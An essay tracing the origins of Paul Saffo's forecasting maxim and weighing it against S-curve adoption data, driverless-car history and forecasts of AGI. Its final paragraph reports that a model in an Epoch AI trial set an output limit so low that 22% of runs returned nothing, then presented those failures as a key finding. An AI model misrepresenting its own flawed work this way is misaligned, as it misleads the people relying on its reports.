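# "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance": Paul Saffo's forecasting maxim and its bearing on AI timelines

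## Where the saying comes from

"Never mistake a clear view for a short distance" is a forecasting maxim which warns that a future that is easy to picture may still be a long way off. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster who worked for many years in Silicon Valley, made it well known, and he says that an old cowboy taught it to him when he was a small child. Saffo applies it to new technologies in general. Some people also cite it as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, later than enthusiasts do. Saffo himself spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. How much the maxim can prove about AGI depends partly on whether it sums up research, which a sceptic could ask to see, or is ranch wisdom that a forecaster found useful, which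 has to be justified case by case. The evidence about its origin points mostly to ranch wisdom, though the ranch itself is hard to document.

### Saffo and the word "forecaster"

Saffo holds degrees from Harvard College, Cambridge University and Stanford Law School. As an undergraduate, he studied a mix of anthropology, computer science and the history of science. He recalled in Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998) that he went into law because he thought technology and society would meet there. He counts this as his first lesson in forecasting, because he was right about the large picture but had not foreseen that a lawyer's life would mean "doing a lot of boring things that only lawyers do".

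By the late 1990s Saffo was a director at the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit research and consulting firm in Menlo Park, California, that did long-range planning for large companies and government agencies. He later taught at Stanford. He has also sat for many years on the board of the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. An early board page, Long Now Foundation's *Paul Saffo*, listed him when he was still running the Institute.

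Saffo insists on being called a "forecaster" and refuses the title "futurist". He told Educom Review that he objects to "futurist" partly because the word belonged to an early twentieth-century Italian movement that he describes as neo-Fascist. He also said that people who call themselves futurists generally describe what the world will be like without explaining how it will get there, which brings them close to prediction, the "cardinal sin" of his business. In a February 2006 *San Francisco Chronicle* interview, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Paul Saffo interview* (2006), he distinguished the two by motive, calling futurists "advocates for a certain kind of outcome" and himself "a professional bystander".

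The bystander maps a "cone of uncertainty", the range of possible outcomes, which widens the further ahead one looks. Saffo distinguishes this kind of forecasting from prediction, which assumes that events are already fixed and that people can at most glimpse them early. Forecasting assumes that people who know the range can still influence where in it they end up.

The distinction matters to the maxim because advocates tend to have a clear view. They have spent years filling in the details of one outcome, and they want it to come. But in the oldest dated version of the saying, Saffo includes forecasters, his own profession, among those who mistake a clear view for a short distance.

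### The record from 1992 onwards

That version comes from an interview, "Paul Saffo and the 30 Year Rule", in *Design World* number 24. Sean Murphy reproduces a paragraph of it in *Paul Saffo "Best Strategy is Ready, Fire, Steer"*, a page of quotations on the SKMurphy blog for entrepreneurs. Saffo presents the maxim there as a lesson about new technologies that people constantly forget. He describes someone standing on a ridge and looking across a great forest at a mountain. The peak seems close enough to touch until the traveller enters the forest and has to beat a way through the trees. Saffo says that mistaking a clear view for a short distance is "the mortal sin" of both entrepreneurs and forecasters.

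The interview certainly exists, because Saffo's own website lists one with that title, in that magazine, in 1992. We depend on Murphy's transcription for its wording. There is no particular reason to distrust the transcription, which gives an issue number and sounds like Saffo. Murphy copied out only a short passage, which doesn't mention a cowboy, but the cowboy could be elsewhere in the interview.

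The cowboy first appears in a dated source five years later, in an interview for the trade paper *InfoWorld* by Richard Adler, a former colleague of Saffo's at the Institute. Saffo's list dates the interview to 1997. In *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview*, Adler (1997) asked what mistakes people typically make when they try to envision the future. Saffo talked at length about what consumers want (entertainment first, information fourth or fifth) before giving "the most important rule", which he said he had learned as a small child "from an old cowboy where I was raised". He did not name the man or the place.

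The saying is good literal advice for a rider, because distant hills look nearer than they are in clear, dry air. Saffo applied it to technology. He said that something can seem "terribly obvious and terribly necessary" and still not happen quickly, and he invited readers to think of everything that had seemed obvious in 1980 and had yet to arrive. His use of "necessary" can be read as adding that a strong need for something, like a clear view of it, doesn't make it arrive sooner.

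From the mid-2000s, the saying appears regularly in other people's notes on Saffo. Jim McGee, a blogger, heard Saffo open a conference for chief information officers in Phoenix in November 2005. The following month he put the saying at the top of a report, *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting*, but he does not say whether Saffo used it there. Murphy put it first in a list of quotations on foresight in October 2006.

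In January 2008 Saffo gave a talk, *Embracing Uncertainty*, for the Long Now Foundation. In his summary of the talk, Stewart Brand puts the maxim under the rule "Change is never linear", at the end of a point about S-curves, the pattern of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

Two records of the saying survive from 2009. *Top 10 Paul Saffo Insights* (Kelley, 2009) summarises a talk at the World Innovation Forum that May and lists as the seventh insight that "the innovators' trap is mistaking a clear view for a short distance". In June Saffo told Big Think, an online interview series, that this was perhaps the simplest rule one can draw from the history of technology. The transcript has "clearer view", probably a transcription error. Saffo added a point the saying leaves out: even the most expected futures tend to arrive late "and in completely unexpected ways".

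A twenty-minute talk posted on YouTube in December 2013 has the maxim as its title. Saffo was still using it in a more recent episode of the podcast Hsu Untied, *Paul Saffo, Forecaster and Futurist*.

### Its absence from the lists of rules

Saffo likes to set out his method as numbered rules, and one would expect the most important of them to have a number. It never seems to get one. McGee took down seven rules in Phoenix:

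1. Know when not to make a forecast.
2. Overnight successes come out of twenty years of failure.
3. Look back twice as far as forward.
4. Hunt for prodromes (a medical word for early symptoms).
5. Be indifferent, in the sense of not confusing what you want with what is likely.
6. Tell a story or, better, draw a map.
7. Prove yourself wrong.

The maxim is only the epigraph. Brand's summary of the 2008 talk lists eight rules, and the maxim is a comment on one of them.

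Saffo's best-known list of forecasting rules is in "Six Rules for Effective Forecasting", his article in the *Harvard Business Review* of July/August 2007. As the Long Now Foundation listed them on its blog, the rules are to draw the cone of uncertainty, look for S-curves, welcome whatever doesn't fit, form strong opinions but give them up easily, look back twice as far as one looks forward, and recognise when not to make a forecast. The maxim is not one of the six.

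There is only thin evidence that the sentence appears in the body of the article. The best evidence is a blog post from the month the issue came out, *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, in which Nova summarised the article at length and closed with a handful of "less organized quotes that I liked". One is "Son, never mistake a clear view for a short distance". Next to it are a remark by the forecaster Roy Amara about overestimating the short term, a joke of Saffo's about broken clocks, and William Gibson's line on the uneven distribution of the future. Nova does not say that these quotes came from the article, though a reader would naturally assume so, and does not attribute the "Son" line to anyone.

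The article certainly contains the idea behind the maxim, whether or not it contains the sentence itself. Nova quotes Saffo as writing that the slow early part of an S-curve is "much longer than most people imagine", and that it is always safer to bet on events unfolding slowly than on a sudden shift. That may explain why the maxim is not a separate numbered rule. Saffo uses it to help audiences remember the rule about S-curves.

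### Kevin Kelly's version, and a rancher

Quotewise's *Don't mistake a clear view of the future for a short distance* credits that slightly longer version of the saying to Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, and gives no source. The wording probably comes from a book that Kelly published in 1998 and reissued online ten years later. In the part called *Let Go at the Top* (1998), under the heading "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance", Kelly names Saffo as the person behind the idea and quotes him: "We tend to mistake a clear view of the future for a short distance." Kelly then restates the point without quotation marks. Quotewise's exact wording is not in the passage and looks like a blend of Kelly's heading and Saffo's sentence. Kelly may have used it elsewhere, but on this evidence the saying should be credited to Saffo, whom Kelly was quoting.

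Kelly added a worked example. In the early 1990s the company behind the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had the best printed encyclopaedia and a worldwide sales force, and could see that CD-ROMs were coming. To make the switch, it had to give up paper and door-to-door selling, which were most of what it knew. It spent millions, lost large numbers of salespeople and came close to collapse, and by the time it had finished its CD-ROM, Microsoft had published a better one. Kelly pictures two peaks with a desert between them. A firm cannot jump across, so it has to stay in business while it crosses the desert, where neither the old product nor the new one makes money. This is more specific than anything in Saffo's recorded explanations. It attributes the delay to the halfway stages losing money, and implies that the delay would be shorter wherever those stages pay for themselves.

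The other stray version, which is not credited to anyone famous, appears in an essay by Katherine Fulton for Indy Week, a North Carolina newspaper she had helped start. She wrote that a futurist friend liked to repeat some advice he got from a rancher when he was young: "Son, never mistake a clear view for a short distance." The essay is undated, but it looks back twenty years to the paper's beginnings in the early 1980s and mentions "this winter's coordinated global peace movement", which suggests 2003. Fulton applied the saying to herself. At 27 she had a clear view of a strong, self-sustaining newspaper and thought it would take about three years to build. She edited the paper for nearly ten, and every year she and her colleagues produced a new three-year plan for breaking even.

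The friend is probably Saffo, since the story matches in everything except that the cowboy has become a rancher. Fulton worked at Global Business Network, a small firm that helped organisations think about their futures, and Saffo wrote for the firm's book club in 2005, according to his list of *Essays*. If the friend was Saffo, the essay shows that he was telling the story with "Son" in it several years before Nova wrote the line down, so Nova need not have found it in the *Harvard Business Review*. But the essay would not independently confirm the story about the cowboy, since Fulton would only be repeating what Saffo had told her. If the friend was somebody else, the story is more doubtful, because two people in the same line of work would be claiming the same childhood memory.

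### What rests on Saffo's memory

Records show that Saffo was using the maxim by 1997, and by 1992 if Murphy's transcription is accurate. They also show that he habitually credited it to a cowboy. The only evidence for the cowboy and his exact words is Saffo's memory of something he heard as a small child and recounted in print decades later. Nothing contradicts his account, and people do remember such things. But the sentence is so well balanced that Saffo may have refined it somewhat over years of lecturing.

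Web searches find no printed use before 1992, by Saffo or anyone else, and no proverb of the same form among riders, sailors or hikers. This is weak evidence that no older example exists, because such searches cover little of what newspapers and books printed before the 1990s, where one would most likely be. A thorough search of digitised archives could quickly find one.

The significance of an earlier use would depend on its source. An earlier interview with Saffo would only change the date. If the sentence appeared in an older ranching memoir or collection of Western sayings, Saffo's cowboy would not have coined it, but the story would be easier to believe because people in cattle country would be known to have talked this way. A business speech from the 1970s would weaken the story, because it would be a rather more likely source for a forecaster in Menlo Park.

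## What the saying claims about technological change

People judge how far away a mountain is partly by haze. In an example from a Mississippi State University lesson on depth perception, a large cactus that shows a lot of detail is probably close, because dust and moisture in the air blur the fine detail of anything miles away. This cue depends on the air, so it is useless on the Moon. In dry desert air, the rider sees well but underestimates the distance by applying a rule of thumb from hazier country.

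Applied to technology, the saying means only that a clear picture of a finished invention is not evidence that the invention is near. People can form the picture about equally well whether the invention is five years away or fifty, so having it should not change a forecaster's odds. Nor does a clear picture imply that the invention is far away. Many inventions that people foresaw clearly did arrive soon, which is consistent with the maxim because it doesn't specify how far away any invention is. Anyone who argues that a technology must be remote because enthusiasts can describe it so well is also inferring distance from clarity, as the rider did, but in the opposite direction.

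The maxim does not apply to every kind of clarity. Saffo's traveller on the ridge sees the peak but not the forest in between. Someone who can list the remaining steps in developing a technology, with a cost and a likely duration for each, has some evidence about how long it will take.

Saffo often goes further than his maxim. According to the summary of his Hsu Untied interview, he warns that technological changes which look obvious "usually take forever to arrive". This claim about how technologies behave could be wrong, and it needs support from outside the maxim. Saffo relies mostly on the S-curve for that.

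### The S-curve and two opposite mistakes

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted a technology by year t, t0 is the year in which half of them have, and k sets the steepness. With k = 0.5 a year and t0 = year 20, the number of users grows by about 65% a year in the early years, but from so small a base that hardly anyone notices for a long time. The table compares this curve with a straight line that climbs from zero to 100% over 40 years.

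| Year | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 15 | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 92.4% | 62.5% |
| 30 | 99.3% | 75% |

Someone who expects steady progress along the line will expect the technology to have a quarter of the market in year 10, find that it has less than 1% of customers, and probably conclude that it has failed. After year 20, the same line is far below actual adoption.

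Forecasters who look at the data can also guess too low if they assume that adoption will keep growing by the same amount each year. In year 15 adoption stands at 7.6%, up from 4.7% the year before. Adding the same 2.9 percentage points a year for five more years gives about 22% for year 20, when the true figure is 50%. The same calculation made in year 10 gives about 3% for year 20.

Around year 15, growth visibly changes from slow to fast. Saffo calls this takeoff point the inflection point, but mathematicians use that term for the moment of steepest growth, which in this example is year 20.

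Saffo warned against both overestimating change early and underestimating it later. Nehrlich (2004) reported in *Talk by Paul Saffo* that Saffo, speaking at the research centre Xerox PARC, said people who project the future in a straight line end up "wrong twice". His first rule of innovation was to know where you are on the curve. McGee, who heard him the following year, admitted he had thought only about the early overestimates. The 2007 article's advice to bet on slowness applies before takeoff. The article adds that once takeoff comes, "people commonly underestimate the speed with which change will occur", a sentence Nova also quotes. The maxim covers only the early mistake, so it would be bad advice in year 16 of the example.

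Even before takeoff, the advice to bet on slowness is less useful than it seems. If the slow stage lasts twenty years, a forecaster who predicts every January that takeoff will not come that year will be right nineteen times and wrong only in the year it comes, when an accurate forecast matters most.

### Amara's law and the twenty-year rule

The two mistakes together make up Amara's law, the remark that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future and, from 1984, Saffo's boss. It is uncertain when he first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 without saying where it appeared. Saffo told the science writer Matt Ridley that Amara had the idea long before they met, and that the first instance is probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. In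 the same reply, which Ridley printed under his newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Saffo said that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s. Futility Closet quotes a version from *Libraries of the Future* (1965), in which the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider already called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

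Amara considered his law an observation, and it doesn't explain why the pattern occurs. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics behind it, attributes the early disappointment to friction. Even when a product works in the laboratory, purchasing departments have to approve it, it has to be compatible with existing systems, and people have to be trained and change their habits. The column's best example is digital music. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving songs across a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted this, but nobody had the licences or the means of payment to make it a lawful business. Those took years to develop, first through Apple's iTunes and then through streaming, and they eventually changed how the whole industry earned its money. Friction delayed the technology's effect, but the new arrangements that gradually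 built up around it made the eventual effect larger than anyone had planned.

Saffo's own explanation, according to Nehrlich's notes, is that people are stubborn and hate change, so a technology catches on only once a generation has grown up with it. He derives from this his rule that an overnight success takes twenty years.

Saffo's favourite illustration in 2004 was Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration in San Francisco of a working mouse, graphical interface, hypertext and word processing. Ordinary buyers got most of this 16 years later with the Macintosh in 1984, and it became commonplace with Windows in 1990, after 22 years. Television, a 1930s invention, took off only in the early 1950s, a wait that Saffo put at "20 years, plus time out for a war" in the passage of the 2007 article that Nova quotes.

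The delays in these cases were real and long, but the figure of twenty years is much less certain. SKMurphy's *Another Perspective on Paul Saffo’s Forecasting Talk Aug 28* dates the start of the Internet's run-up to 1988, when the Internet was nearly twenty years old. But Saffo had told Educom Review in 1998 that the Internet was about twenty years old when the World Wide Web appeared, several years after 1988. He also traced hypertext, the Web's other source, to a term from the early 1960s and an idea from the 1940s, which makes the wait thirty or fifty years, depending on the starting point. An invention has several possible starting dates and several possible dates of success, so one can usually choose a pair about twenty years apart.

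Saffo has also taught a thirty-year version. As the Shorenstein Center's *Paul Saffo, at The Institute For The Future* summarises it, no audience is ready for a technology in its first decade out of the laboratory, and it often fails. In the second decade it starts to take hold, still with many failures, and the third wave follows. A fair summary of his view is that the process takes about a generation, give or take a decade. That estimate is a useful corrective for someone who expects results in three years, but it is too imprecise to date anything.

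### Robot cars

In his 2008 talk, Saffo said that "inflection points are tiptoeing past us all the time", citing the desert races for driverless cars held in 2004 and 2005 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. No car finished in 2004, and according to the talk's summary only four left the starting line. In 2005 all 23 started and five finished. He expected cheap sensors to cause a "robot takeoff" at the end of the decade.

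Saffo had noticed something important, but driverless taxis were still a long way off. Twenty-one years after the second race, the largest American driverless taxi service is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, it operated in 15 US cities at the end of October and had given 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars, as cited in September by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

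Growth has been uneven. Hubbard (2026) analyzed the California regulator's latest ride counts in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Over the whole quarter, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard. Hong reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. In mid-November, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country after a ban in California, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). It had already stopped freeway driving for more than two months earlier in the year.

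This history contains two delays, one in making a technology work and one in getting it adopted. For more than a decade after the desert races, engineers were still trying to make a car that could cope with city traffic. The public had nothing to adopt, so no adoption curve applied. The slow work of getting permits, building depots and expanding to new cities began only after that. Engelbart's mouse already worked in 1968, but its adoption had to wait for cheap computers and willing buyers. The S-curve and the twenty-year rule are mostly about this second delay. The first has little to do with customers' resistance to change.

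In the late 2010s, Ridley used Amara's law to make a testable forecast about self-driving cars. He would "almost guarantee" that in ten years there would be a rash of reports that the cars were further away than people had thought. He ventured that ten years after that, such pessimism would look foolish as the cars started "popping up everywhere". Ridley was using the law to argue for patience, but Waymo is ahead of his timetable, so his forecast seems to have been somewhat too slow.

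### How far the model can be trusted

An S-curve is easy to draw once adoption is complete, but a forecaster has only the early part, which doesn't show how high the curve will go. Suppose the technology in the worked example has a rival with the same k that will never appeal to more than 10% of the same market, and that reaches half of that ceiling in about year 15.4. In year 10 the rival has 0.63% of the market and the original has 0.67%, a difference no survey would detect. By year 20 the rival has 9% and the original has 50%. While adoption is low, the curve is practically an exponential, and a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can produce the same exponential as a higher ceiling with a later one. Early data therefore determine the growth rate but not the ceiling or the date of takeoff.

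One of Saffo's own examples has this problem. In his 2009 talk, as Kelley noted, he said that the online world Habitat had failed twenty years before, that others had failed after it, and that Second Life had then taken off. Second Life did take off, but it levelled off well short of becoming the mass medium many people expected at the time. The rule about twenty years of failure correctly identified a success but didn't indicate how large it would be.

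Whether a technology seems to have taken off also depends partly on the chart's scale and what its vertical axis measures. If the worked example is plotted up to year 12, on an axis that stops at 2%, the line is almost flat until about year 8 and then rises steeply. If it is plotted up to year 30, on an axis that stops at 100%, those first twelve years look flat and the bend comes at about year 15. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upwards represent equal percentage growth, the line climbs straight and then flattens near the top, with no upward bend. On a chart of Waymo's own ride numbers, 2025 looks like a takeoff. But its rides are still far below 0.1% of the hundreds of millions of car trips that Americans make every day, and by that measure the takeoff has yet to come.

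Saffo's examples of television, the mouse and the Internet are all technologies that succeeded. He advises entrepreneurs to look for something that has been failing for twenty years, but to judge that advice we would need to know how many such failures continue for another twenty, which a list of successes can't show. Gelman (2018), in *We’re putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, published his correspondent Palko's attempt to list large goals that turned out much harder than people had expected in about 1970, starting with the war on cancer. Palko thought that rapid progress after 1945 had led even researchers in the relevant fields to promise results within a decade. His list supports the maxim more strongly than Saffo's examples do, because the people involved saw their goals clearly and were still very far from reaching them. But Palko deliberately collected disappointments,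 so his list can't show how common they are.

Forecasts recorded in advance provide a fairer test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found that fewer than half had come about in time. Saffo warns about this kind of error, but the test could hardly have caught the opposite kind, since a list of expected innovations omits the ones nobody expected. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Forecasters judged the timing much better in computing because they could extrapolate from a long, steady fall in costs.

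Saffo told Adler in 1997 that the way technologies spread "has not changed substantially in four centuries". *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010), the best-known measurement of adoption speed, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries. Contrary to Saffo's claim, newer technologies arrived sooner after invention than older ones. The average lag was 45 years, with large differences between countries and between technologies. That average includes poor countries as well as rich ones, so it doesn't contradict a twenty-year wait in California. But the differences and the trend are evidence against treating any such number as a constant, and by 2004 Saffo himself was telling the audience at Xerox PARC that the cycle seemed to be quickening.

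## The case that the saying tells against early dates for AGI

Saffo spoke to audiences of singularity enthusiasts at least twice, in 2007 and 2008. There is no record of him telling them that they had mistaken a clear view of AGI for a short distance, although one remark from 2008 comes close. Anyone who uses the maxim to argue against early dates therefore has to supply most of the argument themselves.

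### What Saffo told the enthusiasts

The Singularity Summit, held at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007, would have been a natural occasion for Saffo to use the maxim. The Long Now Foundation (2007) announced that he would speak, and Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the attendance at about 600. The programme listed his talk, "Machines of Loving Grace: Anticipating Advanced AI", straight after one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that with enough effort a good singularity could be nine years away. The two men then shared a panel.

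Neither surviving account of Saffo's talk mentions the maxim. An attendee who had hoped to hear what lay ahead wrote for the Long Now Foundation that Saffo instead reminded the audience that artists and poets nearly always show the technological future as awful, and warned that people who can imagine only an awful future will get one. He then read the one piece he could find that portrays a world run by computers favourably. Reason's *A Thought From the Singularity Summit* identifies it as Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", from 1967 or 1968, in which deer stroll past computers. The organisers put recordings of the talks online at the time, but searches find no surviving recording or transcript of Saffo's, so he may have used the maxim.

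He came closer in November 2008, in a keynote at Convergence 08 in Mountain View, California. Lincoln Cannon (2008), in *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote*, reported him saying that people who look to the future tend to "compress all the exciting things together", whereas history has long dull stretches. Saffo also questioned the event's premise, asking whether technologies were converging or growing more diverse. The audience reacted badly when he said they were wrong to consider themselves the best long-term thinkers and gave that title to religious fundamentalists.

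The remark about compression fits the singularity, because the usual story puts human-level AI, superintelligence and the end of most diseases within a few years of one another. But people who believe that story have a reason to expect these events so close together. As Bailey explains, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that intelligence used to improve intelligence would reinforce itself. If Good was right, the events would come close together, and the duller history before them would be a poor guide.

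Saffo was not consistently sceptical about AI either. In a 2008 answer for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers, he admitted that he had been wrong to think his own job was safe from computers. He now believed that "in the not too distant future" the best forecasters would be machines. That same year, he expected a robot takeoff by the end of the decade.

In *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World*, another answer for Edge, Saffo (2015) wrote that he was terrified both by a world with robust AIs and by a world without them. He assumed that superintelligence would come eventually but gave no date. He predicted that people would have lesser AIs firing weapons and formulating policy long before then. He also called intelligence "a continuum and not a threshold". On that view, there is no single point whose distance one could misjudge, and the question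 of when AGI will arrive has no answer until somebody defines AGI.

According to the summary of the undated Hsu Untied episode, Saffo warned that obvious changes arrive slowly "before suddenly happening all at once". He was talking about technology in general, but someone who thinks AI has reached the sudden part could quote those words in favour of an early date.

Web searches find no essay, paper or talk in which a named person other than Saffo applies the maxim to the date of AGI or of a singularity. People may well use it that way in conversation or on social media, which such searches cover badly. Several writers have made much the same argument in their own words, and their versions give a sceptic more to work with than the maxim does.

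### The steps that the picture leaves out

How much the maxim matters to an AGI forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at the date. If someone expects AGI in 2029 because they can imagine an AI colleague in detail, the maxim removes their grounds for that date. It doesn't weaken a forecast of 2029 extrapolated from a trend in test scores.

The saying supports a later date only if the picture people have of AGI leaves out unsolved steps and they fail to allow for them. This is plausible. Someone can imagine an AI running a laboratory and making discoveries without having to work out how it would notice that an experiment had gone wrong.

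*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, explains that the missing steps are hard to list because some problems appear only after earlier ones are solved. Engineers can't put a driverless car on the road and learn about windblown rubbish until it can keep to its lane, and it can't cover enough miles to meet many fire engines until it copes with rubbish. Nobody seems to have foreseen that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Estimates of the whole task therefore grow as the work advances. The essay concludes that forecasts which extrapolate from current abilities "are always likely to be optimistic", and puts AGI decades away.

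Overlooked problems can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster lists three unsolved problems and gives each an 80% chance of being solved by 2030. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the forecaster missed three more such problems, the chance of solving all six is about 26%.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the problems are independent. One general advance can solve several of them together, and some turn out not to need solving. The 2023 essay itself notes that people once assumed a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, and more recently that passing an advanced biology exam would take substantial reasoning. Both turned out to be easier, so forecasters can overlook shortcuts as well as obstacles. The essay also described language models as succeeding at tasks that a qualified person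 could do in a few minutes without revision, which is no longer a fair description. Predicted dates that slip for years may also stop slipping. The essay judged driverless cars "not ready for prime time" in 2023, but Waymo's growth has since made that verdict out of date.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes a more careful version of this case. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes, among them "believing the current benchmark is the last one" and forecasting what could happen instead of what will. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord thinks much depends on whether AI research is mostly hill climbing (a series of small, measurable improvements) or relies on rare creative ideas such as connectionism, which seeks to build intelligence from networks of simple units. Current models may manage the hill climbing, but he thinks they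 have yet to show that they can produce the rarer ideas. Ord doesn't conclude that AGI is remote. He wants people to spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, and he thinks governments still give too little weight to the possibility that it will arrive soon.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, raised a different difficulty at the 2007 summit. *Singularity Summit* (2008) quotes him asking whether a woman watching the first hot-air balloon leave Paris in 1783 would have looked forward to reaching any country within 24 hours or worried about airport noise. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) reports his point as being that people in 1783 were not asking the right questions about flight. In Saffo's maxim, the view is clear and only the distance is in doubt. If Brooks's comparison holds, people who describe life after AGI in detail may have the wrong picture of it,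 and it is hard to date the arrival of something that won't arrive in the form they describe.

### Nine years, ten years, and a window to 2030

Some of the dates that enthusiasts set for AGI have already passed. The New Atlantis (2009) noted that Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006, and that by 2009 his estimate was seven years. His 2007 talk was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". All three estimates imply 2016, so Goertzel didn't keep moving the date back, which AI forecasters are often accused of doing.

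Goertzel had a vivid picture of how it would happen. His company, Novamente, was building AI babies and pets to release into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where residents would play with and teach them. The singularity had not arrived by 2016, and the large advances since then have come by a quite different route, from language models trained mostly on text. This looks like a textbook case of the mistake the maxim describes, although Goertzel had made the date conditional on a serious effort and could fairly say that nobody made one. That condition made his forecast hard to refute, and therefore of little use as a date.

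Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., is a better example for the sceptic because he attached no such condition. Bailey quotes him telling the same summit that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". The ten years ended in 2017. Ray Kurzweil, who joined by video link, expected AIs before 2030, a date that has not yet passed.

The oldest of these forecasts is also still open, with four years left. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, repeated those dates and told friends who asked that events were on schedule. His bar was high, since he meant creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

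Vinge's forecast counts against the idea that a clear view always makes people impatient. He saw the singularity as clearly as anybody, and he placed it between 12 and 37 years away. In his 1993 essay, reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". In February 2007 he devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), to the possibility that he was wrong. If 2030 passes without a singularity, his miss will be stronger evidence for the sceptics than Voss's, because he allowed for the difficulties and still underestimated them.

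The failed forecasts of Voss and Goertzel are limited evidence. A conference on the singularity invites people who expect one soon, so it is unsurprising that some of its speakers predicted dates that were too early. Palko's list of disappointments has the same limitation.

### Evidence from 2026

The best current evidence for a long distance comes from people who call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and set out its outlook. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal"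 technologies too.

Their example is medicine, where an AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors start from this delay and ask whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster. They contrast their outlook with that of the AI chief executives who predict a century of progress in a few years. They link to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for this prediction, "Machines of Loving Grace", which has the same title as Saffo's talk.

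Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a gap of this kind in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some rough arithmetic shows how a large gain in one step can produce a modest gain in the whole. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the other work on a release as slow as before. If coding is a share p of the original work, the new time per release is (1 − p) + p/2.8 of the old one. For releases to rise by 30%, that has to equal 1/1.3, which makes p about 36%. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, until something also sped up the other 64% of the work. These numbers are only illustrative, because coding activity isn't quite the same as speed and 180% is the top of the range.

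Two other sets of results come from tests of what AI can do, which makes them more relevant to AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan's evaluation project, CRUX, tested whether AI can automate AI research, the step that most forecasts of explosive progress depend on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how the team gave frontier agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

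Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly, though they are also best able to judge its quality. An agent did better in the first CRUX experiment, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). It built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, and needed help only once, when it could not find some credentials it had stored. The difference between the two experiments fits what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones.

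The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks taken from that work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders applied the same standards that Epoch uses for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65%, and said that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

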